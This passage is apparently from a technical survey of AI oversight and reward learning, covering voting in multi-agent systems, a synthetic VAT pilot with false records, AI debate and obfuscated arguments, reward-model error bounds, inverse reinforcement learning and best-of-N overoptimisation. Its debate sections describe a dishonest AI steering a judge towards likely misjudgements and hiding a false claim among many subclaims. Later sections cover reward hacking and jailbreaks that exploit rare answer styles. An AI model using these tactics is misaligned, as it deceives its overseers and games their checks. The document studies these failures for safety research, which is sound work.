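In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on well over the one or two steps expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious answers reduced that number. The error rate rose to about 10% when an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens (word fragments), and badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. MAKER therefore discards overlong and badly formatted answers and asks again, whereas many systems would repair the format. Rewording the question between votes might make the errors less correlated, but a model that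 misunderstands a rule may do so in every wording.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses systems in which agents solve parts of a task and check one another's work. It proves thresholds for when such systems can resolve all the parts, but it treats every failure as a missing answer and excludes correlated failures and confident wrong answers.

### How finely to split: a pilot on VAT

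Santos tested whether the finest split is always the best, as MAKER's success might suggest, in a pilot study of value added tax (VAT). Each of the 40 synthetic cases describes a sale, and the system has to classify the goods, determine which country's rules apply, find the rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the seller or the customer accounts for the tax. A rule-based program supplied the right answer to each of the five subtasks.

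Santos kept the subtasks, tools and language model the same and changed only the number of workers, each with its own instructions and access to part of the information. The table shows the share of correct final answers over five runs of each case. For the last column, Santos replaced the output of one subtask in each case with a false record in the correct format.

| Workers | Normal runs | With one false record |
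|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 31.0% |

Two or three workers did best in normal runs, and where the errors began suggests a reason. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong at the choice of country. With five workers, only 6 of 46 did, but 39 first went wrong at the final decision, where a worker had to reconcile four records it had not produced. This difficulty does not arise in the Tower of Hanoi, because the arrangement of the disks contains everything the next worker needs.

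The pilot is too small to establish that an intermediate split is best. Two workers scored 6 percentage points higher than five, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 12.5. None of the four comparisons Santos chose in advance was significant after correction for multiple tests. Santos also gave a single agent a longer prompt so that it used about as much text as the two-worker system. It scored 76.5%, and the 6.5-point gap between the two could also be due to chance.

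The false records had a much larger effect. They matched the required format, so the automatic checks rarely stopped them, and later workers treated them as facts. The system replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and other workers might already have used the original. Losing an answer did far less damage. When Santos forced one worker to time out, the system retried, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 points regardless of the number of workers.

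With a single worker, a timeout raised accuracy from 72% to 88%. The system apparently redid the whole case about twice and kept a version that passed the checks, which took almost three times the usual number of tokens. Repeating the whole task may therefore provide part of the benefit of splitting it, at least where a program can check the result.

### Subtasks that only a person can judge

Sometimes a person's judgement is the only standard for a subtask, and a long plan may need more judgements than anyone has time to make. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the whole plan, and a person examines only the small part that their argument leads to.

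Suppose a delivery plan has 1,024 stops, and a resident could rate the disturbance at each stop from 0 to 10. System A claims that the ratings would add up to 900, with 500 from the first half of the plan and 400 from the second. System B chooses a half to dispute, and A divides that half's total in the same way. After ten rounds a single stop is left, and a person settles the dispute by rating it. If A's figures are all correct, B cannot reach a stop where A is wrong. If A's total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong too, so B can keep choosing a wrong half until it reaches a wrong rating.

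Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved a general result of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They consider a fixed procedure that would answer the question correctly, with human judgement at some steps. The honest system can win with little more work than carrying out the procedure once, even if its opponent has far more computing power. The number of human judgements needed to settle the debate does not grow with the length of the procedure.

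Human judgements vary, so the theorem has a second version for judgements that are partly random. It requires that small changes in the probabilities of the individual judgements cannot greatly change the probability of the final answer. This condition is necessary because small errors can add up over the subtasks. In the delivery plan, if A adds 0.3 to its prediction for every stop, the total rises by about 307, but no single rating is far enough off for one resident's opinion to reveal the error.

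Debate also requires the judge to be more than accurate on average. A dishonest system B can steer the argument to whichever stop the judge is most likely to misjudge. A judge who is right about 99% of stops could therefore decide most debates wrongly if B can predict which 1% the judge gets wrong.

The split may also omit something. Residents who rate one lorry at a time may find each tolerable, although thirty in one night would keep the whole street awake. The debate would then correctly establish a total that does not measure what the residents care about.

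#### Obfuscated arguments

The 2023 theorem assumes that both systems argue about a fixed procedure that the honest one can carry out. In an open debate, a dishonest system can choose how to divide its claim, and it can divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that its opponent knows one must be wrong but cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020.

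Suppose a number N is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest system claims that N is prime. It splits this into 1,000 smaller claims, each that N has no factor in a certain range. The honest system can quickly show that N is not prime by running a standard test. But finding the range that contains a factor would require progress on factoring N, and no known method for ordinary computers can factor such a number in a reasonable time. If the honest system disputes a range at random, it will probably pick one where the claim is true and lose.

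The same difficulty applies to checks on groups of subclaims. In the model that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use, a group check passes only when every subclaim in the group is right, so a pass confirms them all. A failed check identifies a wrong subclaim only when all the others are already known to be right.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

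For the number N, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% probability of containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent with one of the subclaims being false, without showing which, so the estimator can still reject the claim that N is prime. To show that any of the probabilities is wrong, the prover would need to know something about where the factor is, but it cannot find the factor either. The proof shows that, under its assumptions, an honest system needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

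The main condition is that a true claim must have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence can be stable, but a chain of 1,000 subclaims that must all be true is not. If the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, it gives the whole chain a probability of only 37%. If all the subclaims are true, each estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and human judgements are rarely precise enough to reveal an error that small.

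A million-step plan that a single bad step would ruin is even less stable. If people were the only judges of its steps, an honest prover would not be guaranteed to win with the obvious step-by-step argument, even if every step were correct. The prover would need a different argument that still holds when people are slightly unsure about each part.

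## How errors in a learned reward turn into lost value

A search certificate limits the planning error. By the identity in the first section, regret also includes the amount by which the proxy undervalues the best policy and the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Both amounts depend on which plans the proxy gets wrong, but training measures only its average error.

### Errors that are small everywhere

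Suppose the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than e at any step. With a discount factor g, the errors add up to at most e/(1 − g), so the proxy return of every policy is within that amount of its true return. Each outer term of the identity is at most that large, and the middle term is at most the planning error, so

regret ≤ 2·e/(1 − g) + planning error.

With g = 0.95, e = 0.1 and perfect planning, the bound on lost value is 4, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 20. The loss can be this large. If one action earns 0.6 per step forever and another earns 0.4, a proxy that scores both at 0.5 is off by only 0.1 on each. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing the second action loses 0.2 per step, or 4 in total after discounting.

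The bound can also be much too high. If a task never ends early, a proxy that scores every step 5 too high has e = 5 but still ranks all policies correctly. The two outer terms add up to the proxy's error on the chosen policy minus its error on the best one, so only differences between errors matter. In the three-plan example, the errors on A, B and C are −1, 0 and 9. Each plan is a single choice, so the factor 1/(1 − g) drops out and the bound is 2 × 9 = 18. The largest difference between two errors is 10, and the actual regret is 8.

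If the best policy's true return exceeds every other policy's by more than 2·e/(1 − g), a perfect planner will choose it, so the regret is zero. But to use this fact or the bound, someone has to know an e that holds for every possible step. An engineer can sometimes check this for a formula with two inputs, but a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, too many to check individually.

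### Average error and coverage

A reward model learns from plans drawn from some source, often the reference policy, and its test error is an average over more plans from the same source. The planner chooses plans with different frequencies than the source does, and may mostly choose plans that the model scores incorrectly.

Write d(x) for the probability of plan x in the data, p(x) for its probability under the new policy and r(x) for the proxy's error on it. The policy's expected error is the sum of p(x)·r(x) over all plans. Each term of this sum equals p(x)/√d(x) times √d(x)·r(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, so

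expected error ≤ √( Σ p(x)²/d(x) × Σ d(x)·r(x)² ).

The right-hand sum is the mean squared error on the data, and the left-hand sum is the policy's coverage, so the expected error is at most the square root of the product of the two. Coverage is 1 if the policy draws plans with the same probabilities as the data source. It grows as the policy puts more probability on plans that are rare in the data, and it is infinite if the policy can choose a plan that the data source never produces.

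Suppose 1,000 plans are equally common in the data, and the proxy is wrong by 1 on only one of them. The mean squared error is 0.001.

| Number of plans the policy picks from at random | Coverage | Limit on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

If the proxy gives a score of 1 to a bad plan worth 0, and correctly scores every other plan at 0.99, a perfect planner picks the bad plan and loses 0.99. If the other plans are worth exactly 1, all the plans tie under the proxy, and the regret can reach 1 because the planner may pick the bad one.

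The middle rows overstate the damage that one bad plan can do. A policy that picks from 100 plans including the bad one has an expected error of 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.10. A policy would reach that limit, with the same mean squared error of 0.001, if the proxy were wrong by 0.1 on each of the 100 plans it picked from.

Applying the inequality to both outer terms of the identity gives

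regret ≤ (√coverage of best + √coverage of chosen) × √(mean squared error) + planning error.

For tasks with many steps, p measures how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the error terms are divided by 1 − g. The coverage of the best policy is fixed once the data are collected, but the coverage of the chosen policy depends on how hard the planner optimises. A planner can limit the chosen policy's coverage by drawing N plans from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score, since this makes no plan more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For a pessimistic planner, only the coverage of the best policy and the amount by which the planner lowers the scores of rare plans matter.

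### Low training error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has a low error on its data but leads to a policy with large regret. They ask which data distributions rule this out. They measure error as the average absolute error divided by the range of the true reward. They divide regret by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so that regret lies between 0 and 1. A data distribution is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads a perfect planner to a regret below L.

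The positive result covers any distribution that gives every action in every state some probability. For each L there is then an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − g)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest data probability) × L.

Returns can vary by at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − g, so the permitted error is at most about 0.7 times the smallest data probability times L. With a million equally common state-action pairs and L = 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Real data are less even, so the smallest probability is even lower. A better proof could not relax this requirement much, because the bound is tight up to a factor of √2.

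#### Unsafe data

In practice, developers stop training at some achievable error, and for any fixed ε, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L but its state-action pairs make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model could then give the maximum reward to everything this policy does and be exactly right everywhere else. Its errors are no larger than the range of the reward and affect less than a fraction ε of the data, so its average error, as a fraction of that range, is below ε. The bad policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so even a perfect planner may choose it.

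In his own summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri (2025) gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model learns to penalise helpful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Answers in such unusual styles are rare in the training data, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its average error.

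Collecting different data may not solve the problem. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles that have no answers in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one style must have a share of 1% or less. Every data distribution is therefore unsafe in this case.

Fluri and colleagues also showed that, for planners without regularisation, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. Any mixture of two safe distributions is therefore also safe. But writing down the inequalities requires knowing the true reward, and a developer who knew it would not need a reward model.

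All these results concern the worst case. One bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if no realistic training method would produce that model. Neural networks often generalise better than worst-case theory suggests, and a network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in twenty languages may well penalise them in another. Fluri and his co-authors offer the mismatch as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, but they leave open how much of the problem it explains.

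#### What regularisation repairs

Developers of language models usually penalise the new policy for departing from the reference policy. The standard penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/d(x)) over the new policy's replies x, where p(x) and d(x) are the probabilities that the new and reference policies assign to x.

Fluri and colleagues also prove a positive result for such penalties. The data must again include everything, and the error must be small enough. If the reference policy can also be improved on even after the penalty, the new policy has less regret than the reference policy. This guarantee is useful when the reference policy is good, but it does not ensure that regret falls below an arbitrarily chosen L.

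Their negative result still holds in a weaker form, which requires the worst policy's share of the data to be below ε/(1 + C) instead of ε, where C depends on the penalty and the task. They also prove a theorem for the KL penalty that covers the usual training on human comparisons. Data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives some bad reply a low enough probability. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which give almost all possible replies a tiny probability.

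A short calculation shows why the penalty does not prevent this. Under a KL penalty of weight w, the best policy gives each reply x a probability proportional to d(x) exp(s(x)/w), where s(x) is the reply's score. Let w be 0.1, and suppose all ordinary replies have the same score and one bad reply has a true value 1 lower than theirs.

| Probability of the bad reply under the reference policy | Error in its score that makes the new policy choose it 99% of the time | Contribution to the average error |
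|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.8 | 0.0000028 |
| One in a trillion | 4.2 | 0.0000000000042 |

As the bad reply becomes rarer, the necessary error in its score grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its share of the training data falls in direct proportion. A larger penalty weight would require a larger error, but the same pattern would hold.

A small KL divergence does not imply good coverage either. For example, a policy might give a 10% chance to a reply that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy, and otherwise follow the reference policy. Its KL divergence would be only about 1.7, but its coverage would be about ten million.

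### Distances between reward functions

Average error on data is a poor guide to regret, so researchers have looked for a better way to compare a learned reward with the true one. Subtracting one from the other does not work, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values without changing any decision. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action, meanwhile, are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour.

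*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignore such irrelevant differences. It relies on an earlier theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes can turn one into the other.

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping assigns a number to each state, then adds g times the next state's number to each reward and subtracts the current state's. If a depot has the number 10 and g is 0.95, a van gains 9.5 when it drives in and loses 10 when it leaves one step later. After discounting, the 10 is also worth 9.5, so the detour earns nothing extra.
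- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

To compare two rewards, a STARC distance first replaces each with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. It then divides each representative by its size to remove scaling, and measures the distance between the results.

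For a single choice between plans, the procedure reduces to subtracting the average score and then dividing by the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose plans A, B and C have true values 10, 8 and 2 and proxy values 9, 8 and 11. On a version of the distance that runs from 0 (same order) to 1 (opposite order), the two sets of values are 0.96 apart. If the proxy instead undervalues plan C by 9, scoring it −7, the distance is 0.09. The average error is the same in both cases, but the regret falls from 8 to 0.

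#### Bounds from both sides

Suppose the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another. Skalse and colleagues prove that the switch to the policy it prefers can lower the true return by at most

U × (range of true returns) × distance,

where U is a constant for the task. The bound holds for every such pair of policies, so it still applies if the planner stops before it reaches the optimum. They also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, there is a pair of policies for which the loss is at least another constant times the same range and distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

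The two bounds have a geometric explanation. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Each reward defines a direction of improvement on the set of possible weightings. If the true and learned rewards point in nearly the same direction, moving in the direction of one cannot reduce the return under the other by much, and the possible loss grows with the angle between them. STARC distances measure that angle, up to constant factors.

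An earlier distance called EPIC removes differences due to shaping and scaling, but not those due to redistribution. The EPIC distance between two rewards can therefore be positive even when they always rank policies identically. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

The distance is harder to estimate in large tasks. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The distance should be 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the two were in the right order, but such estimates are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound. The calculation also requires the true reward, which is unknown for a deployed reward model, so a developer can't use it to certify one. A researcher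 can invent a true reward, test how close a learning method comes to it and choose the method accordingly.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what people do, instead of asking them to compare plans, and infers which reward would explain their behaviour. This needs a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The simplest model assumes that they always act optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often, with a temperature parameter that sets how consistently they do so.

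Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people tend to discount the future hyperbolically, not by a constant factor per step, and are often sensitive to risk. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they use a STARC distance to work out how far wrong assumptions about such behavior can distort the inferred reward.

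Assuming the wrong temperature does no harm, because it scales all rewards equally and so leaves the ranking of policies the same. If someone takes the better of two routes 73% of the time, a program may estimate that the routes differ in value by 1, or by 0.5 if it assumes a lower temperature, meaning more consistent choices.

#### A wrong discount factor

An arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor can do great harm. Suppose a person discounts by 0.95 per step and can go straight to a destination or stop at a shop on the way. Adding 950 to the reward for entering the shop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change this person's behaviour, because the discounted loss, 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, cancels the gain. No amount of observation can therefore distinguish the original reward from the changed one.

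A planner that discounts by 0.96 values the changes at 950 − 960 = −10, so it will reject the detour even if the detour is really worth 5 more than the direct route. Larger numbers can make the distortion arbitrarily large, and reversing their signs biases the planner toward the detour instead. Two rewards that fit the person's behaviour equally well can therefore be a distance of almost 1 apart, so whichever reward the program infers must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

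A reward can be at most 0.5 away from one that values all policies equally. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, rewards, but their formula gives about 0.71.

#### Wrong beliefs about the environment

Mistakes about how actions work have the same effect. In an example from the same paper, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right leads straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left get the same values with opposite signs, the person behaves identically under both rewards. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a robot goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

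#### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Even with a perfect model of how behaviour depends on reward, a program has only a sample of behaviour to learn from. If a Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature parameter of 1 values one action 0.01 above another, they choose it 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference they choose it 49.75% of the time, so an observation error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Someone this close to indifferent loses little from the wrong choice, but the standardised distance between the two rewards is still 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward has this problem. Considering only rewards of a fixed size does not help, because shaping can bring a reward to that size without changing any preference.

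#### How serious the problem is

These proofs allow any reward that fits, including one that gives 950 for entering a shop. If a program considers only rewards between −10 and 10, the planner in the shop example could misjudge the detour by at most 0.2, but relying on that limit requires some assurance that the true reward lies in that range. Experiments also look less alarming than the theorems. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

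Learning the model of behaviour from the same data is not a general solution. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that if a program searches for the simplest joint explanation of what someone wants and how they choose, degenerate explanations always fit the data. For example, a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises the negative of that reward.

### Large errors that do no harm

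The bounds so far limit the damage a given error can cause, but even a large error may cause none. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study programs that repeatedly choose an option, observe its true reward with noise, and fit a model too simple to represent the true rewards exactly.

In their main example, the model must score two options in the ratio 3 to 1, so it scores them 3t and t and fits t to the observed rewards. Suppose the options are really worth 20 and 18. Observing only the first option gives t = 6.7, observing only the second gives t = 18, and any mixture gives a value in between. Even with the best choice of t, the largest error is 8.5, so the bound from the start of this section would allow a regret of 17. But t is always positive, so the model always scores the first option higher, and the program loses nothing by following it.

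The condition for this is that the model ranks the truly best option highest, however often the program has tried each option. In the example, this holds if the first option is better and both are worth more than zero, or if the second is better and both are worth less than zero. If the options are worth 18 and 20, the model still ranks the first higher, and the program loses 2 every time it follows the model. If they are worth 20 and −3, t becomes negative once the program has tried the second option more than 20 times as often as the first, and the model then ranks the worse option higher.

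For a linear model with k adjustable numbers, Banerjee and Gopalan reduce the condition to a finite check. Any k options with suitably independent features determine the model exactly, and every model obtained this way must rank the best option first. When the condition holds with some margin, the total regret of two standard learning methods grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. But in the worst case, a wrong model causes a loss in every round proportional to its error.

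In a task with several steps, the condition is more demanding. The program fits action values backwards from the last step, and each fit uses the one for the step after it. The condition requires that whenever the later fit ranks the best action first in every state, the earlier fit does too, whatever values the later fit assigns. If this holds, the program finds the optimal policy with high probability after enough episodes. The number of episodes needed depends on the margin, which is how far the observed frequencies can differ from the true ones before the condition fails. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 0.01, about 80,000 episodes are enough for 95% confidence.

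Checking the condition requires knowing the true rewards, or at least which option is best, so the condition is better for explaining success than for predicting it. The condition also depends on how rigid the model is. A model with one adjustable number cannot overrate a single option without changing the scores of all the others, but a large neural network can, and the unsafe reward models of Fluri and colleagues do. The programs in these proofs also keep observing the true reward of whatever they choose, whereas a planner with a fixed reward model gets no such correction.

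## Picking plans by an imperfect score

A planner with a fixed reward model cannot correct the model's errors, but it can control how hard it optimises the score. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N candidate plans from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It requires no training, and N is its only setting. Raising N gives the planner more good plans to choose from, but also more chances to draw a plan the reward model badly overrates.

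*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret from these two effects for a single request to a language model. In the bounds, R is the highest possible reward, and e is the root mean squared error of the reward model on plans drawn from the reference policy. C is the coverage of the best policy, or of any other policy used for comparison, and is large when good plans are rare among the draws. The worked case below uses C = 10, e = 0.01 and R = 1.

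### A loss that no method avoids

Some regret is unavoidable, however much computing power the planner has and however many plans it draws. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's plans belong to group A and 10% to group B. The reward model gives every plan the same score, but the plans in one of the two groups are actually worth 0.032 more than all the others. The mean squared error is then 0.1 × 0.032², or about 0.0001, so e is about 0.01. A policy that always picks from the better group has a coverage of 10. The scores don't show which group is better, so the planner's expected loss is at least 0.016 in at least one of the two cases.

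Huang and colleagues prove a general version for coverage C of 16 or more. For any method, there is a true reward and a reward model with error e for which the regret is at least e√C/4. This is 0.01 when C = 16 and e = 0.01.

### The two-term bound for best-of-N

Apart from a constant factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R·C·log(R/e)/N + e·√N.

The left-hand term covers the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the best policy's choice. Call a plan's ratio its probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. C is the average ratio of the plans that the best policy picks, so at most a fraction C/M of its picks can have a ratio above M. If N is at least M·log(R/e), the draws almost certainly include a fair substitute for any pick with a ratio of at most M. With M = N/log(R/e), the draws may therefore miss up to a fraction C·log(R/e)/N of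 the picks, and each miss loses at most R.

The right-hand term covers errors in the scores. Best-of-N has coverage of at most N, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section limits the expected error to e·√N.

| N | Loss from missing good plans | Loss from errors in the scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
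| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two terms are equal at N = 277, where each is about 0.17, so the bound for a well-chosen N is about 0.17, up to a constant factor. Their sum is lowest near N = 440, at 0.31, which is only slightly less than at N = 277. At N = 10,000 the error term alone equals the whole range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The regret can grow this way. Suppose one draw in 10,000 is a bad plan worth 0, which the reward model scores at 1, and the model correctly scores every other plan at 0.99. Again e is 0.01. Best-of-N picks the bad plan whenever it is drawn, because it has the highest score. With N = 277, this happens about 2.7% of the time, and the regret is about 0.03. With N = 10,000, it happens 63% of the time, and the regret is about 0.63. The regret approaches 0.99 as N grows.

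Huang and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so a better proof could not give best-of-N a much stronger guarantee. On some problems with small coverage, its regret is about e·√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any N the planner uses, there is a problem with small coverage where the regret is about e^(2/3), while the limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to e. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller therefore improves this worst case for best-of-N only by a factor of 100.

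Best-of-N does much better if no plan has a ratio above some modest limit. With a limit of 10, the bound in the example falls to about 0.07, at N = 46. This condition holds when plans are either right or wrong and the best policy picks at random among the reference policy's right ones. If 10% of draws are right, every right plan has a ratio of 10. But the largest ratio can be far above the average. Suppose a policy picks one plan 0.1% of the time, and the reference policy produces that plan once in ten million draws. The plan's ratio is 10,000, but it adds only 10 to the policy's coverage.

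### Pessimism at the moment of choice

In best-of-N, N determines both how widely the planner searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. Huang and colleagues propose a three-step method, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two by adding a penalty weight w.

1. Draw N plans from the reference policy and score them.
2. Give each plan a multiplier of (score − t)/w, or 0 if its score is below t. Choose the threshold t so that the multipliers average 1.
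3. Draw new plans one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first accepted plan. If N draws pass without an acceptance, return an ordinary draw.

A plan's multiplier is its probability under the method divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose nine of ten plans score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. With w = 0.1, the threshold is 0.44 and the multipliers are 0.6 and 4.6, so the method picks the top plan 46% of the time. The reference policy would pick it 10% of the time, and best-of-10 would always pick it. With w = 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the method always picks the top plan, as best-of-10 does.

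These multipliers give the policy that maximises its expected score minus w times its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. This divergence is half the amount by which the policy's coverage exceeds 1, so the penalty grows linearly with coverage, which determines how much harm errors in the score can do.

The regret of the method is at most a constant times

√C·e + w·C + e²/w.

A large w makes the planner too cautious, which increases the middle term, and a small w makes it rely too heavily on the score, which increases the last. With w = e/√C, about 0.003 in the example, all three terms equal 0.03. Leaving out constants as before, the bound is about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for best-of-N, and it matches the limit for all methods up to a constant. In the problem with the bad plan, the multiplier for that plan is about 4, so the method picks it about 4 times in 10,000.

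Again ignoring constants, the guarantee requires about 3,300 draws, compared with 277 for the best N. The bound holds for every larger N, although extra draws may make the result worse if it was better than the bound to begin with.

#### What a user would have to know

To set N for best-of-N, or w for the pessimistic method, a user needs R, C and e for the request at hand. R is easy to find if the scores have a fixed range. C depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. People could estimate e by judging a sample of the reference policy's plans, but the sample can miss rare errors. In the problem with the bad plan, 90% of samples of 1,000 plans would contain only correctly scored plans, giving an estimate of zero for e.

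If the guess for w is ten times too large or too small, the three terms add up to about 0.35 instead of 0.09, which is no better than the bound for best-of-N with a good N. The practical advantage is that a user only has to tune w and can set N as high as the budget allows.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

The usual penalty for language models, KL divergence, can stay small even when coverage is very poor. Huang and colleagues point out two drawbacks compared with the chi-squared penalty. In some problems, no weight on the KL penalty achieves the pessimistic method's bound. Sampling from the best policy under the KL penalty by accepting and rejecting draws may also take around e^(R/w) draws, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With R = 1 and w = 0.05, that is about 485 million draws, while the chi-squared version takes a small multiple of 20.

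The failure is complete when scores have no upper limit and their errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates a plan by more than t is 1/t³, for any t above 1, and that overrated plans are no better or worse than others. The mean squared error is only 3. A policy that follows the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks a plan overrated by more than a million has a KL divergence of at most 0.001 × log(10¹⁸), or about 0.04. Its average score is about 1,500 higher than the reference policy's, but its true return is the same.

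A heavier KL penalty does not solve this. If the policy picks plans overrated by more than t with probability 1/√t, then as t grows, the gain in score grows roughly as √t while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. So for every penalty weight, some policy has a very high penalised score but no more true value than the reference policy. If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, they can raise the average score of a policy with a KL divergence of 0.04 by at most 0.3. A chi-squared penalty also prevents the problem, because the policy in the example has a coverage of about 10¹², and even a weight of 0.01 would subtract about five billion from its score.

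Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also measured the tails of open reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so this extreme failure may be uncommon now. Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out infinite gains but not large losses, as the rare bad replies in the previous section showed.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

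The best-known measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised language model answers against the small models and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

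As optimisation increased, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the curve d·(a − b·d) fitted the true score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. That divergence is about log N − 1. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at d = 2.5, or N of about 1,400, and falls back to where it started at d = 5, or N of about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on the score, d·(a − b·log d) fitted better. Larger reward models gave a higher peak.

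In the best-of-N curve, the loss b·d² grows with the logarithm of N, far more slowly than the worst-case loss of e·√N. The worst case requires the error to be concentrated in the rarest plans, and the reward models in these experiments did not have errors like that. The large model was a stand-in for people, so the curves do not include its own mistakes.

In 2024, Rafailov and co-authors reported the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Eisenstein and co-authors found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, partly because the models share errors.

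Huang and colleagues replaced the stand-in with correct answers to maths and science questions. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with their own method. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Mistral-7B, for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

| Questions | Small reward model, best-of-N | Small reward model, pessimistic | Large reward model, best-of-N | Large reward model, pessimistic |
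|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| College maths and chemistry (MMLU) | −1.7% | +1.3% | +22.2% | +24.6% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

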